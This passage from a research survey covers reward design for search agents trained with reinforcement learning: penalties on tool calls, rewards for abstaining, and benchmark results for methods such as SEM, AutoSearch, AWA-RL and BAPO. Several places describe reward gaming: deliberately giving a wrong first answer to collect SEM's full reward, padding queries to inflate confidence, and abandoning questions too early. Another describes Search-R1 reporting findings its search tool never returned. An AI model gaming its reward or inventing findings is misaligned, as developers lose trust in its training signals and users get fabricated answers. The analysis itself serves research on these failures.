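where m is the number of calls. A perfect answer earns 1 with no surplus calls, 0.74 with one and 0.61 with two. Answers below the threshold earn only the first term, so they get no credit for saving calls.

The record builds up over 120 attempts at each question, since training goes through the questions ten times with 12 attempts each time. If 20% of attempts skip the search and 10% of those are right, each attempt has a 2% chance of setting n to 0, and the chance that at least one of the 120 does so is 91%. Requiring two lucky successes would lower this only to about 69%, because successes keep adding up. The SAAS rule works better because it requires a proportion, two out of four fresh attempts.

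The ablations on HotpotQA fit this concern. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO made 2.16 calls per question and reached 63.1% accuracy, as judged by another model. Adding only the call penalty reduced calls to 1.03 per question and accuracy to 58.1%.

The full method did better, at 64.2% with 1.62 calls, because it also gives the agent written guidelines during training. Every five training steps, a language model compares good attempts with bad ones and writes guidelines, which go into the prompt with an example of a successful attempt. Early guidelines cover the output format, later ones cover searching for specific details once the agent has identified the key subject, and the last ones cover keeping calls to a minimum. The agent doesn't need the guidelines after training. With the guidelines and the example but no penalty, it reached 65.3% with 2.06 calls, so adding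 the penalty lowered the score by about one point.

On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks in these experiments, the trained LightSearcher agent averaged fewer calls on questions it got wrong (1.26) than on those it got right (1.34). ReSearch, an agent trained with an outcome reward, made more calls on questions it got wrong (2.39) than on those it got right (2.23). The LightSearcher paper suggests that its agent cuts back on excessive retrieval for questions it gets wrong, but the agent could equally have given up too soon.

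### A draft answer before the next search

*SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) takes another approach, requiring the agent to begin every attempt with a preliminary answer, before any search. If that answer is right, the agent earns full reward if it stops and nothing if it searches anyway. If the answer is wrong, the reward depends on a second answer, which the agent must write after a search.

This is a much harsher penalty than 0.05 per call, and the agent doesn't know whether its draft is right. Let q be the chance that the draft is right, and r the chance that a search leads to the right answer when the draft was wrong. Stopping earns q on average, while searching earns (1 − q) × r, so stopping pays whenever

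q > r / (1 + r).

With r = 0.5, the agent earns more by stopping as soon as it is more than one third sure of its draft. At q = 0.4, stopping gives 40% accuracy and a reward of 0.40. Searching could raise accuracy to 70%, if the agent keeps every draft that was right, but it earns only 0.30. Even if searching always found the answer, the agent would earn more by stopping once it was more than half sure.

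An agent can also exploit the formula by deliberately writing a wrong first answer, then searching and collecting the full reward for a correct second answer. It could search on every question without penalty, and its first answers would no longer show what it knew.

Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on a mixture of MuSiQue, which they expected to need search, and MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions that they expected the model to answer from memory. The agent then searched on 97.4% of MuSiQue questions, 1.8% of MMLU questions, and 97.5% of questions from HotpotQA, which it hadn't trained on. But in Tang and colleagues' tests, the same base model correctly answered 28.3% of HotpotQA questions without search. The agent seems to have learned which kinds of question need a search, but not which individual questions it could already answer.

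The school mathematics problems in GSM8K test this further, because no search should help with them. The 7-billion-parameter agent searched on 14.6% of them and answered 71.8% correctly, while a comparison agent that never searched answered 82.6% correctly. The 14-billion-parameter agent searched on only 0.76% and answered 79.4% correctly. In their discussion, Sha and colleagues attribute the 0.76% to the smaller agent, but their results table lists it for the larger one. They also report that the comparison agents trained badly on this mixture, so the experiment can't show how much the reward contributed.

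In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) ask for a draft answer after every search instead of before the first one. They first made a 14-billion-parameter model search a fixed number of times per question. On NQ, it did nearly as well with one search as with more. On Bamboogle, it improved up to three searches and then got worse. A 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two searches on Bamboogle, while a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the search limit.

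Their training method finds the earliest step, t, at which the draft matches the reference answer. Each step up to t earns 0.4 / t − 0.05, for a total of 0.4 − 0.05 × t, so finding the answer in one search earns 0.35 and in three searches 0.25. Each later search is penalized 0.1. If no draft is ever right, each search earns 0.025, whereas a fixed penalty per call would penalize those searches.

The drafts come only after a search, so AutoSearch can't detect a question that needs no search. As the formulas stand, it even rewards the first search, because each draft that improves on the earlier ones earns an extra reward and an agent that answers from memory has no drafts to score. Consistent with this, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.04 to 1.09 searches on the three single-fact benchmarks, including TriviaQA, where the untrained model can answer more than half the questions from memory.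 AutoSearch therefore seems to remove redundant searches but not the first search when none is needed.

Average accuracy did not fall. Across six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent matched the reference answer exactly on 48.0% of questions with an average of 1.27 searches, compared with 46.8% and 2.36 for the better of two Search-R1 agents. The smaller agent scored more than seven points higher than the best comparison agent, probably because Sun and colleagues also changed the rewards for format and answer quality.

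Such comparisons between agents depend heavily on who runs them. Sun and colleagues measured HiPRAG with 7 billion parameters at 35.9%, and Tang and colleagues measured it at 49.8%. Sun's group counted only exact matches and Tang's group used a judge model, but their figures for Search-R1 differ much less.

### Confidence in the query

β-GRPO, the training method in *Search Wisely*, uses the model's own certainty as its evidence. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Wu and colleagues take the lowest probability among all the tokens in an attempt's search queries and call it the attempt's confidence. A correct answer earns 1 if this confidence is above a threshold, β = 0.4, and 0 if it isn't. Correct answers without a search earn 1.

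The rule indirectly penalizes additional searches, because a longer series of queries is more likely to include an unlikely token. If each query independently clears the threshold 90% of the time, a correct attempt keeps its reward 90% of the time with one search but only 73% of the time with three. An agent could also raise its confidence by copying the question's wording into the query, but that higher confidence would be little evidence of whether it needs to search.

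An agent trained from scratch with this reward didn't learn to search effectively. Wu and colleagues therefore started from a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent that could already search, much as SAAS delays its penalty. For a fair comparison, they continued training one copy with the confidence rule and another with the ordinary outcome reward. Average accuracy was 34.4% with the confidence rule and 30.9% without it.

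The over-search rate fell from 21.1% to 19.9%, and the under-search rate fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Accuracy rose as well, so the drop in under-search is probably a real improvement. The drop in over-search is small, and a single run is weak evidence that it is real. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave average accuracies of 34.1% and 33.6%, so the value of β made little difference.

### Do the agents learn where the boundary is?

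An agent can cut its searches without learning which questions need one, for example by always searching once. Detecting this requires counting searches separately for questions the model can answer from memory and questions it can't. The tests of IKEA, a method from 2025, come closest to this.

IKEA gives correct answers a bonus, which shrinks with each search, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*. With the settings used in training, the bonus is 0.6 with no searches, 0.4 with one, 0.2 with two and nothing with three. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and 0 if it didn't, whereas a fixed penalty would score the wrong answer lower if the agent had searched.

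Suppose a correct answer itself earns 1, and a search wouldn't change the agent's chance p of being right. Guessing earns 1.6 × p on average, and one search earns 1.4 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p). Searching earns more when p is below 0.2, so the agent should search when it is very unsure and answer from memory when it is more confident.

The training questions are also split evenly between those the model could answer from memory beforehand and those it couldn't. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes this mixture as teaching the agent to search only when its own knowledge is insufficient.

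A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with IKEA reached 48.4% accuracy with 1.07 searches per question, compared with 48.6% and 1.86 searches without the extra reward term. Removing only the 0.05 reward for failed searches lowered searches per question to 0.89 and reported accuracy to 43.2%. That accuracy figure may be too low, because it averages in a score of 0.21 on one group of questions where the other two agents scored 20.7 and 25.2. If the 0.21 was meant to be 21%, the average should be about 45.8%, and the small reward raised accuracy by nearly three points instead of five.

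The tests used separate sets of known ("easy") and unknown ("hard") questions. On NQ, the 3-billion-parameter agent had learned to search once on almost every question, averaging 1.00 searches on easy questions and 1.02 on hard ones. A 7-billion-parameter agent searched more on the hard questions, averaging 0.59 searches on easy questions and 0.89 on hard ones in NQ, and 0.60 and 1.20 in HotpotQA. But another agent of the same size, which started from a version of the model without instruction training, averaged 1.00 on both sets of NQ questions.

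According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, R1-Searcher++ combines a penalty with a training step that rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, so that the model needs fewer lookups later. This can make a necessary search unnecessary, but only for facts that stay true, so the agent would still have to look up last night's football score.

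## Does rewarding "I don't know" stop the guessing?

The designs in the previous section change what a search costs, but not what an agent earns for admitting that it doesn't know. Under most of these rewards an admission earns 0, the same as a made-up answer. A three-way reward separates the two:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 0 for a wrong answer
- r for abstaining, where r is a number between 0 and 1

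An agent that is right with probability p earns p on average by answering and r by abstaining, so it should answer only when p is greater than r. With r = 0.4, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.3 less on average than abstaining.

### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, because even an unlikely guess might score. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

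They mainly criticize benchmarks, but an outcome-only reward grades answers the same way and directly trains the model. They also note that search doesn't solve the problem, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. A small test in *BAPO* fits this. A 7-billion-parameter model, told to say "I don't know" if it couldn't solve a question, said so on about 19% of 80 questions. A version of the same model trained to search with a reward for correct answers said so on under 4%, while its accuracy rose from 41% to 51%.

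Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks give 0 for abstaining and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. For t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. This is the three-way reward on a different scale. Adding t/(1 − t) to every score and multiplying by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so r = t. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the two scales produce identical updates. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, which corresponds to r = 0.5.

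The proposed benchmarks would also state t in each question so that a model can adapt to it. A model trained with one fixed r learns a single threshold, which may be wrong for a user who minds errors more than the developer did.

### What a fixed reward does

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter search agents with several fixed values of r. Some agents started from scratch, while others first had supervised training on 5,000 successful search transcripts written by a stronger model.

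When the agent started from scratch with r = 0, it answered 49.3% of questions correctly. With r = 0.05 or r = 0.1, it refused 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. With r = 0.2, it refused 92.1% and still got none right.

GRPO's rescaling can probably explain this. The break-even rule can't, because at r = 0.05 an agent should refuse only when it has less than one chance in twenty of being right. With rescaling, if 15 of 16 attempts at a question are wrong and one abstains, the abstaining attempt has an advantage of +3.9 for any r above 0, the same as a lone correct answer would get. If one attempt is right, one abstains and 14 are wrong, the abstaining attempt has an advantage of only −0.06 at r = 0.05. So the update strongly encourages abstaining when no attempt succeeds and barely discourages it when one does. Early in training, when the agent can't search well, most groups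 have no successful attempt.

*KARL* (2026) describes the same mechanism as an "abstention trap". Once every attempt in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning. Supervised training helps the agent avoid the trap because an agent that can already answer many questions produces more groups with a correct attempt.

The agents with supervised training didn't collapse. The table shows their results per 100 questions, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Precision is the share of answered questions that the agent got right.

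| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 0.559 |
| r = 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 0.649 |
| r = 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 0.708 |
| r = 0.8 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 0.747 |
| Adjusted to each question | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 0.662 |

A fixed reward of 0.2 for answering "I don't know" removed 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also removed six right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

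Adding unanswerable questions to the training data didn't work reliably. With a right-or-wrong reward and 30% unanswerable questions, the agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions, while the agent with supervised training refused 1.8%.

### The courage factor

The last row of the table is Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL (short for abstention-aware reinforcement learning). It sets r separately for each question. Before the main training, an agent trained without any reward for abstaining attempts each question, and its success rate is the estimate p. Anything below 0.05 counts as 0.05. The reward for abstaining is then

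r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is what they call the "courage" factor. A lower γ makes abstaining less valuable, so the agent tries more questions. At γ = 0, r is 0 and the reward is the ordinary outcome-only one.

| Estimated chance of being right | r with γ = 1 | r with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
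| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The paper describes p^γ as the expected reward for answering. But a correct answer earns 1, so an agent with probability p of being correct earns p on average. It should answer when p is greater than 1 − p^γ, the reward for saying "I don't know". The threshold is 50% for γ = 1 and about 25% for γ = 0.2.

A fixed r of 0.25 would give nearly the same threshold as the adjusted reward with γ = 0.2, but a smaller difference in reward between answering and abstaining. On a question with p = 0.5, answering beats abstaining by 0.37 under the adjusted reward and by 0.25 under the fixed one. At p = 0.1, abstaining beats answering by 0.27 under the adjusted reward and by 0.15 under the fixed one. The larger differences may explain why the adjusted reward kept four more right answers per 100 questions than a fixed r of 0.2, with about the same number of wrong ones.

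A second adjustment guards against collapse by lowering r when the agent abstains on a larger share of attempts than the estimates predict, and raising r when it abstains on a smaller share. Suppose a question has r = 0.4 and a predicted share of 30%. If the agent keeps abstaining on 60% of attempts, r falls to −0.2, less than the reward for a wrong answer. If it abstains on only 15%, r rises to 0.7. With this adjustment, the agent trained from scratch no longer collapsed. At γ = 0.2, it answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%.

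AWA-RL's gain in overall quality appears in its paper as both 2.9% and 5.2%. Both figures match the results tables, where RA-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, rose from 0.556 to 0.585. That is a gain of 2.9 percentage points, or 5.2% of the starting value. RA-F1 puts little weight on avoiding errors. The agent with r = 0.2 gave 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one that almost never abstains, but its RA-F1 was slightly lower, at 0.553.

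The adjusted agent's average loss in accuracy came entirely from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8% and the agent abstained on 34.1% of questions. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it was as accurate as the outcome-only agent or slightly better. It abstained on only 13.7% of MuSiQue questions, although MuSiQue was by far the hardest of the three benchmarks, so difficulty alone doesn't explain when it abstains. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues removed from the training set every question that the model always got wrong. The model can't learn from such questions under an outcome-only reward, but they are the clearest cases for abstaining.

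### Paying for abstention only when every attempt fails

BAPO (boundary-aware policy optimization) needs no estimates made in advance. Its agents make eight attempts at each question, and "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if none of the eight is right. Three rules keep the agent from abusing this:

1. While accuracy is still improving, the bonus is off unless the share of "I don't know" answers falls below 5%.
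2. Once accuracy levels off, the bonus is on. For questions that nobody has answered or declined, the software samples up to two more groups of attempts.
3. Even then, the bonus is off for a question if the eight attempts gave four or more different answers, which suggests that the agent is still exploring.

The ablations in *BAPO*, with a 3-billion-parameter model, show what each part contributes. The figures are averages over four benchmarks of multi-step questions.

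| Version | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |
| Third rule removed | 43.3% | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| All timing rules removed | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| Fixed 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |
| No bonus at all during the early stage | 40.7% | 0.0% | 40.7% |

The last row shows the opposite of the abstention trap. Without the 5% rule, the agent stopped saying "I don't know" during the early stage, and the later bonus couldn't bring the behaviour back because there were no examples left to reinforce.

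The full method was almost as accurate as training on correctness alone, which gave 45.1% with this model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 50.5% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for training on correctness alone, and raised precision from 51.7% to 57.8%. The test sets have only 125 to 200 questions each, so the drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. This agent abstained most often on MuSiQue (about 24% of questions) and least often on Bamboogle (about 6%). This pattern is closer than AWA-RL's to what the difficulty of the questions would predict.

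To check whether the refusals were justified, the BAPO developers gave the refused questions to the agent trained only on correctness. It failed on about three quarters of them, so roughly one refusal in four was on a question the model could have learned to answer.

In one example, the question was where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The first search returned nothing about the film. A 14-billion-parameter agent trained on correctness noted this, searched again, and then wrote that the director was Ralph Pappier, an Argentine film-maker whose name had come up in the results. It used a third search to look up Pappier's birthplace and answered Shanghai. The BAPO agent answered "I don't know", which was honest and took fewer searches.

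Outside search, the case for adjusting the reward is weaker. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the abstention reward using the other attempts at the same question, but this beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate fixed rewards can cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

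### Adding a call penalty

No published experiment seems to have trained a search agent with both a search penalty and a reward term for abstaining. AWA-RL has no call penalty. Its agent can take up to 20 turns, and the only similar deduction is for redundant citations in the final answer. *BAPO* limits its agents to three searches but doesn't penalize searching. Tang and colleagues' reward formula has a search penalty but no term for abstaining. The closest experiment is *Learning When to Remember* (2026), whose reward includes a bonus of 0.5 for correct abstention and small deductions for delay and tokens. But it trains a controller that decides whether a coding agent should reuse an old fix, so abstaining means leaving the fix out.

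The effect of combining the two can be worked out for an idealised agent. Suppose a search costs λ and finds the answer with probability p1, and the agent can tell whether it did. It then answers if the search succeeded and abstains if it failed, which earns on average

p1 × 1 + (1 − p1) × r − λ = r + p1 × (1 − r) − λ.

Abstaining at once earns r, so searching first pays only when

p1 × (1 − r) > λ.

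With r = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, searching is worthwhile only if p1 is above 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six. On harder questions, the agent should say "I don't know" without searching. If λ is 0, a search never lowers this agent's reward, so it skips the search because of the penalty and the abstention reward together.

The table applies this to four questions, using the earlier break-even rules for guessing. Here p0 is the chance of being right from memory.

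| Question | Penalty only (λ = 0.1, r = 0) | Abstention reward only (λ = 0, r = 0.4) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0 = 0.02, p1 = 0.10 | Guess | Search | Refuse without searching |
| p0 = 0.05, p1 = 0.45 | Search | Search | Search |
| p0 = 0.50, p1 = 0.55 | Guess | Search | Search |
| p0 = 0.90, p1 = 0.95 | Answer from memory | Search | Answer from memory |

On the last three questions, combining the penalty with the abstention reward makes the agent do what a developer would want. On the third, the penalty alone would make the agent guess, but adding the abstention reward makes it search. The agent can still earn some reward by abstaining after a failed search, so searching earns 0.63 and guessing earns 0.50.

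On the first question, the combination replaces a guess that is wrong 98% of the time with an honest refusal. But the agent also gives up a 10% chance of finding the answer, and the user may not realise this, because a message such as "not enough information" suggests that the agent looked for information.

The one-in-six threshold assumes that the agent can recognise a failed search. If it can't, it must answer after every search and earns p1 − λ on average, so searching beats abstaining only when p1 is above r + λ, which is 50% with the same numbers.

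The same reasoning applies after each failed search. Suppose the first search has a 45% chance of finding the answer, the second 25% and the third 12%. The third is below the one-in-six threshold, so the agent should abstain if the first two searches fail. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can search or ask a person for help. The agent needs to track only how many searches have failed, and it asks once that number reaches a threshold. If the penalty for asking is small, it asks immediately.

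A high abstention reward makes the problem worse. In AWA-RL with γ = 1, a question with a 10% estimate has r = 0.9, so a penalty of 0.1 would make searching pointless even if it were certain to succeed. With γ = 0.2, r never exceeds 0.45 before the correction for the abstention rate, and at the same penalty searching is worthwhile whenever it succeeds more than about 18% of the time. GRPO's rescaling would further discourage searching, because when every attempt in a group abstains, it favours the ones that searched least, even if λ is tiny.

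Penalizing searches only when the final answer is correct, as Tang and colleagues do, avoids this problem. With their deduction of 0.05 per search, an agent that searches once scores 0.95 if it then answers correctly, and still scores r if the search fails and it abstains. One search therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing at once for any r below 0.95. This method hasn't been tested with an abstention reward, but by this arithmetic it should work better than a flat penalty.

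### A search tool that refuses

Agents struggle to recognise a failed search partly because search engines return their top results even when none is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, changed the search tool without training any of the agents for the change. They took 557 questions and deleted every passage that could answer them from a Wikipedia index. When an agent searched for one of these answers, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

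In three of the agents, Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, abstention rose from 24.4% to 83.7% on average, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised abstention to 92.5%. When the agents were instead shown the irrelevant passages with a warning that they were unreliable, abstention was only 29.2%. The refusal can also lead to extra searches. On HotpotQA, the smaller Qwen3 model went from 1.4 to 4.1 calls per question, but made 1.7 with the added suggestion.

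Search-R1, the agent trained on an outcome-only reward, abstained less than 1% of the time and was wrong on about 94% of the questions. It searched more after each refusal, and in 72% of the wrong attempts its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. Chandradevan and colleagues link this to its training, which never rewarded "unknown". Search-R1 has an older base model and its own prompt, so the comparison isn't well controlled, but it suggests that a clear signal of failure isn't enough to stop the guessing if the agent has learned that only answers are rewarded.

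Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newer models, mostly ignored the refusal for a different reason. They answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. A system prompt telling them to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence worked better than the tool's message, raising abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%. But on the NQ questions, Opus 5.5's right answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Almost all of its new abstentions replaced correct answers, a poor result for the user even though the model followed the instruction.

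These figures come from a tool that always detects when the answer is missing, and real detectors are much weaker. A simple one, based on the search engine's relevance scores and tuned to refuse wrongly on at most 5% of answerable questions, refused at least once on only 16% of the unanswerable questions from NQ and 37% of those from HotpotQA. A language model acting as judge caught 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. Each wrong refusal loses the answer for an agent that obeys the tool. None of these detectors can help an agent that skips the search to avoid the penalty, because the tool can refuse only when the agent calls it.

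## Do the results hold for larger models and longer tasks?

Most of the measurements so far come from models of 3 to 7 billion parameters that answered Wikipedia questions with one to four searches. Commercial agents use much larger models and can make dozens of calls for one request. A larger model can answer more from memory, so it should lose less accuracy by skipping a search, but it may also benefit more from each search. Penalties add up on longer tasks, so a per-call penalty that is small compared with the reward over three calls can exceed the whole reward over fifty.

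### Do larger models over-rely on tools?

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may over-rely on tools unless a penalty discourages it. They base this on the number of searches that two sizes of model made after outcome-only training. If they are right, call penalties matter more for large models than for the small ones in these experiments.

| Training | Benchmark | Searches, 3B | Searches, 7B |
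|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | NQ | 1.74 | 3.28 |
| PPO | HotpotQA | 1.72 | 3.74 |
| GRPO | NQ | 1.43 | 1.70 |
| GRPO | HotpotQA | 1.80 | 2.11 |

The larger model searched about twice as often as the smaller one with PPO, but less than 20% more often with GRPO. The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than model size did under GRPO, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A count of searches also doesn't measure over-reliance, because the extra searches may be useful. Tang and colleagues measured the share of searches that were redundant, and it differed by only about three percentage points across their three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

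In other comparisons, tool use doesn't rise steadily with model size. In *WebSeer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave web tools to three Qwen2.5 models before any search training. On HotpotQA, the 3-billion-parameter model made 4.31 calls per question, the 7-billion-parameter model made 2.95 and the 14-billion-parameter model made 3.57. The order was the same on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. In the experiment by Wu, Lee and colleagues described earlier, a 24-billion-parameter model never used its search tool and a 3-billion-parameter model always did.

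Xie and colleagues found more over-search in complex reasoning models and in deep research systems, which search the web at length and write a report. This offers some support for the claim, but both differ from ordinary models in how developers trained them as well as in size. They also found that over-search gets worse when the search results are noisy and builds up over the turns of a conversation, which is a reason to expect more of it on long tasks.

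### Rewards for long tasks

On a long task, a fixed penalty per call can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. At λ = 0.1, a correct answer after 55 calls would earn −4.5, far less than a wrong answer with no calls. Developers of long-running agents have tried rewarding calls, exempting the first calls from the penalty, and leaving the number of calls out of the reward.

*LexiHorizon* rewards tool calls through the bonus described earlier, because finding a page can take several versions of a query. Its 9-billion-parameter agent searches the live web. The accuracy reward takes one of five values from 0 to 0.9, and each call increases it by 0.5%, up to 15% for 30 calls. A mostly correct answer after 30 calls gets 0.78, while a fully correct answer with no calls gets 0.9, so the agent can't make up for a worse answer by searching more.

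But the bonus probably encourages too much searching on easy questions. The training algorithm rescales rewards much as GRPO does, so when every attempt at a question is fully correct and well formatted, the update favours the attempts with more calls.

The trained agent averaged 54.9 calls. It answered 59.8% of questions correctly on XBench, a web research benchmark, up from 51.1% before training, and it gained 3.9 and 2.1 points on two other benchmarks. The developers don't report a version without the bonus, so its share of the gain is unknown. The main agent keeps all its own reasoning but the full text of only its five latest search results. The developers also report a version that keeps everything and is otherwise the same, including the bonus. That version averaged only 29.5 calls, and its accuracy was 5.9 to 10.2 points lower.

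Another variant had half the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Its tool use fell sharply during training, and by the end a third of its attempts gave no valid answer. Its accuracy on XBench was 22.8%. Long attempts ran out of context before reaching an answer and received no reward, so the smaller context acted as a penalty on long searches even though training still rewarded tool calls.

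*RetroAgent* plans chemical syntheses, so its results provide no evidence about made-up facts. It penalizes calls to a separate model that proposes ways of making a molecule, but only calls 21 through 35. Because a failure earns −1, the 21st call, which carries a penalty of 0.02, is worth making if it raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. Under a fixed penalty of 0.1 where failure earns 0, a call would have to raise it by ten points.

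The 4-billion-parameter agent found a complete synthesis route on the first attempt for 53.3% of 190 test molecules. The table shows what happened when its developers changed the penalties for tool calls and long routes.

| Penalties in training | Success on first attempt |
|---|---|
| Calls and route length | 53.3% |
| Calls only | 51.2% |
| Route length only | 50.8% |
| Both, doubled | 48.3% |

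Removing the call penalty lowered success by 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test runs. Doubling both penalties lowered it by 4.9 points. These figures come from repeated tests of each trained agent, not repeated training, so even the larger gap could partly reflect an unlucky training run. The call penalty may also have applied rarely. In two solved examples, the agent made only four calls that count toward the penalty in one and five in the other.

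RetroAgent also nearly stopped making some calls that no penalty targeted. Its lookups of chemical properties fell from about 11% of calls at the start of training to almost none after ten steps. The main tool already marked which ingredients were for sale, so these lookups probably added little. The software also ended an attempt after several turns without progress, which gave the agent a reason not to use turns on lookups.

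He and colleagues don't penalize or reward calls. They argue that search agents tend to stop at the first plausible answer, so they trained theirs to check answers and revise them. The agent first learned from transcripts by a much larger model, many of which include a wrong answer, a check that exposes it, and a correction. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of

score × α^T − length penalty.

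Here the score measures word overlap with the reference answer, T is the number of answers the agent submitted, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. The agent sees its score after each submission and can submit up to 20 answers. The length penalty is 0 up to a set length and then rises to 1.

Extra searches therefore don't lower the reward until the attempt gets long, but each extra submission does. This gives the agent a reason to check an answer before submitting it. If α is close to 1, however, the agent loses little reward by submitting a guess and reading the score instead of checking. It can't do that in real use, and in the tests it could submit only one answer.

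The table follows the 14-billion-parameter model through training.

| Stage | HotpotQA accuracy | Calls | SimpleQA accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 3.57 | 65.4% | 3.76 |
| After learning from transcripts | 68.8% | 13.43 | 76.2% | 10.82 |
| After reinforcement learning, one submission | 67.3% | 7.38 | 76.0% | 6.15 |
| After reinforcement learning, repeated submissions | 70.9% | 7.91 | 78.9% | 8.61 |

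Reinforcement learning cut tool calls by 20% to 45% without a penalty on them, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. With 512 questions per benchmark, differences of two or three points could be chance. The length penalty may account for some of the cut, since every call adds to the length. Still, an agent that starts out searching too much can learn to search less under a reward that doesn't directly penalize calls. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that redundant searches kept rising in outcome-only training from scratch.

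Only the largest model consistently benefited from learning to make long series of tool calls. After training on the transcripts, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points on HotpotQA and gained 8.1 on SimpleQA, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 5.9 points on HotpotQA and 1.2 on SimpleQA. Both made more than twice as many calls as before. Reinforcement learning then helped the smaller models little, and they often produced repetitive text and malformed calls.

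### Limits set when the agent is used

A developer can also cap the number of tool calls when the agent runs. This doesn't change what the model learned in training, and the developer can raise the cap later. Testing the agent with different caps shows how much accuracy the later calls add.

*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tests an agent that answers questions from a large database of linked facts. Accuracy rose sharply as the cap on tool calls went from 10 to 30, then levelled off. When the cap didn't limit it, the agent needed only 11 to 13 turns on average, yet a cap of 10 cut off 42% of questions in one test set and 46% in the other, so a cap has to allow for the longest searches rather than the average one.

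*You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what someone in a conversation is referring to. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right on 23.2% of 280 examples with one call allowed, 63.9% with six and 73.9% with 16. The table applies rewards from earlier sections to these accuracies to give a rough idea of what call penalties would do on a task of this length. It assumes that the agent uses every call it is allowed.

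| Calls | Accuracy | Fixed penalty, 0.1 | Flat multiplier, 0.9 | OTC cosine, c = 16 | LexiHorizon bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 63.9% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 73.9% | −0.86 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The fixed penalty favours a single call, which would reduce accuracy by 50 points. OTC's cosine favours six calls, which would reduce it by ten points. Only the flat multiplier and the bonus favour the most accurate choice. Even a fixed penalty of 0.01 would cancel the gain from the last ten calls. The other models in this test explored less than Gemini 3 Flash, so their figures might differ.

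More calls don't help every agent. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of hard web research questions about Korea, raising the cap from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. Most models searched more on the questions they got wrong, but that doesn't mean the searches did harm, because harder questions take more searching. In *DeepStress* (2026), which tests research agents with up to 100 calls, several systems stopped improving after a few calls, but models set to reason at length kept improving with larger caps.

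Some agents stop long before they reach their search limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find online. The model was allowed up to 100 searches but made 14 on average, and it answered 12.6% of questions correctly. Liu and colleagues found that it often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. On questions this hard, searching too little looks like a bigger problem than searching too much.

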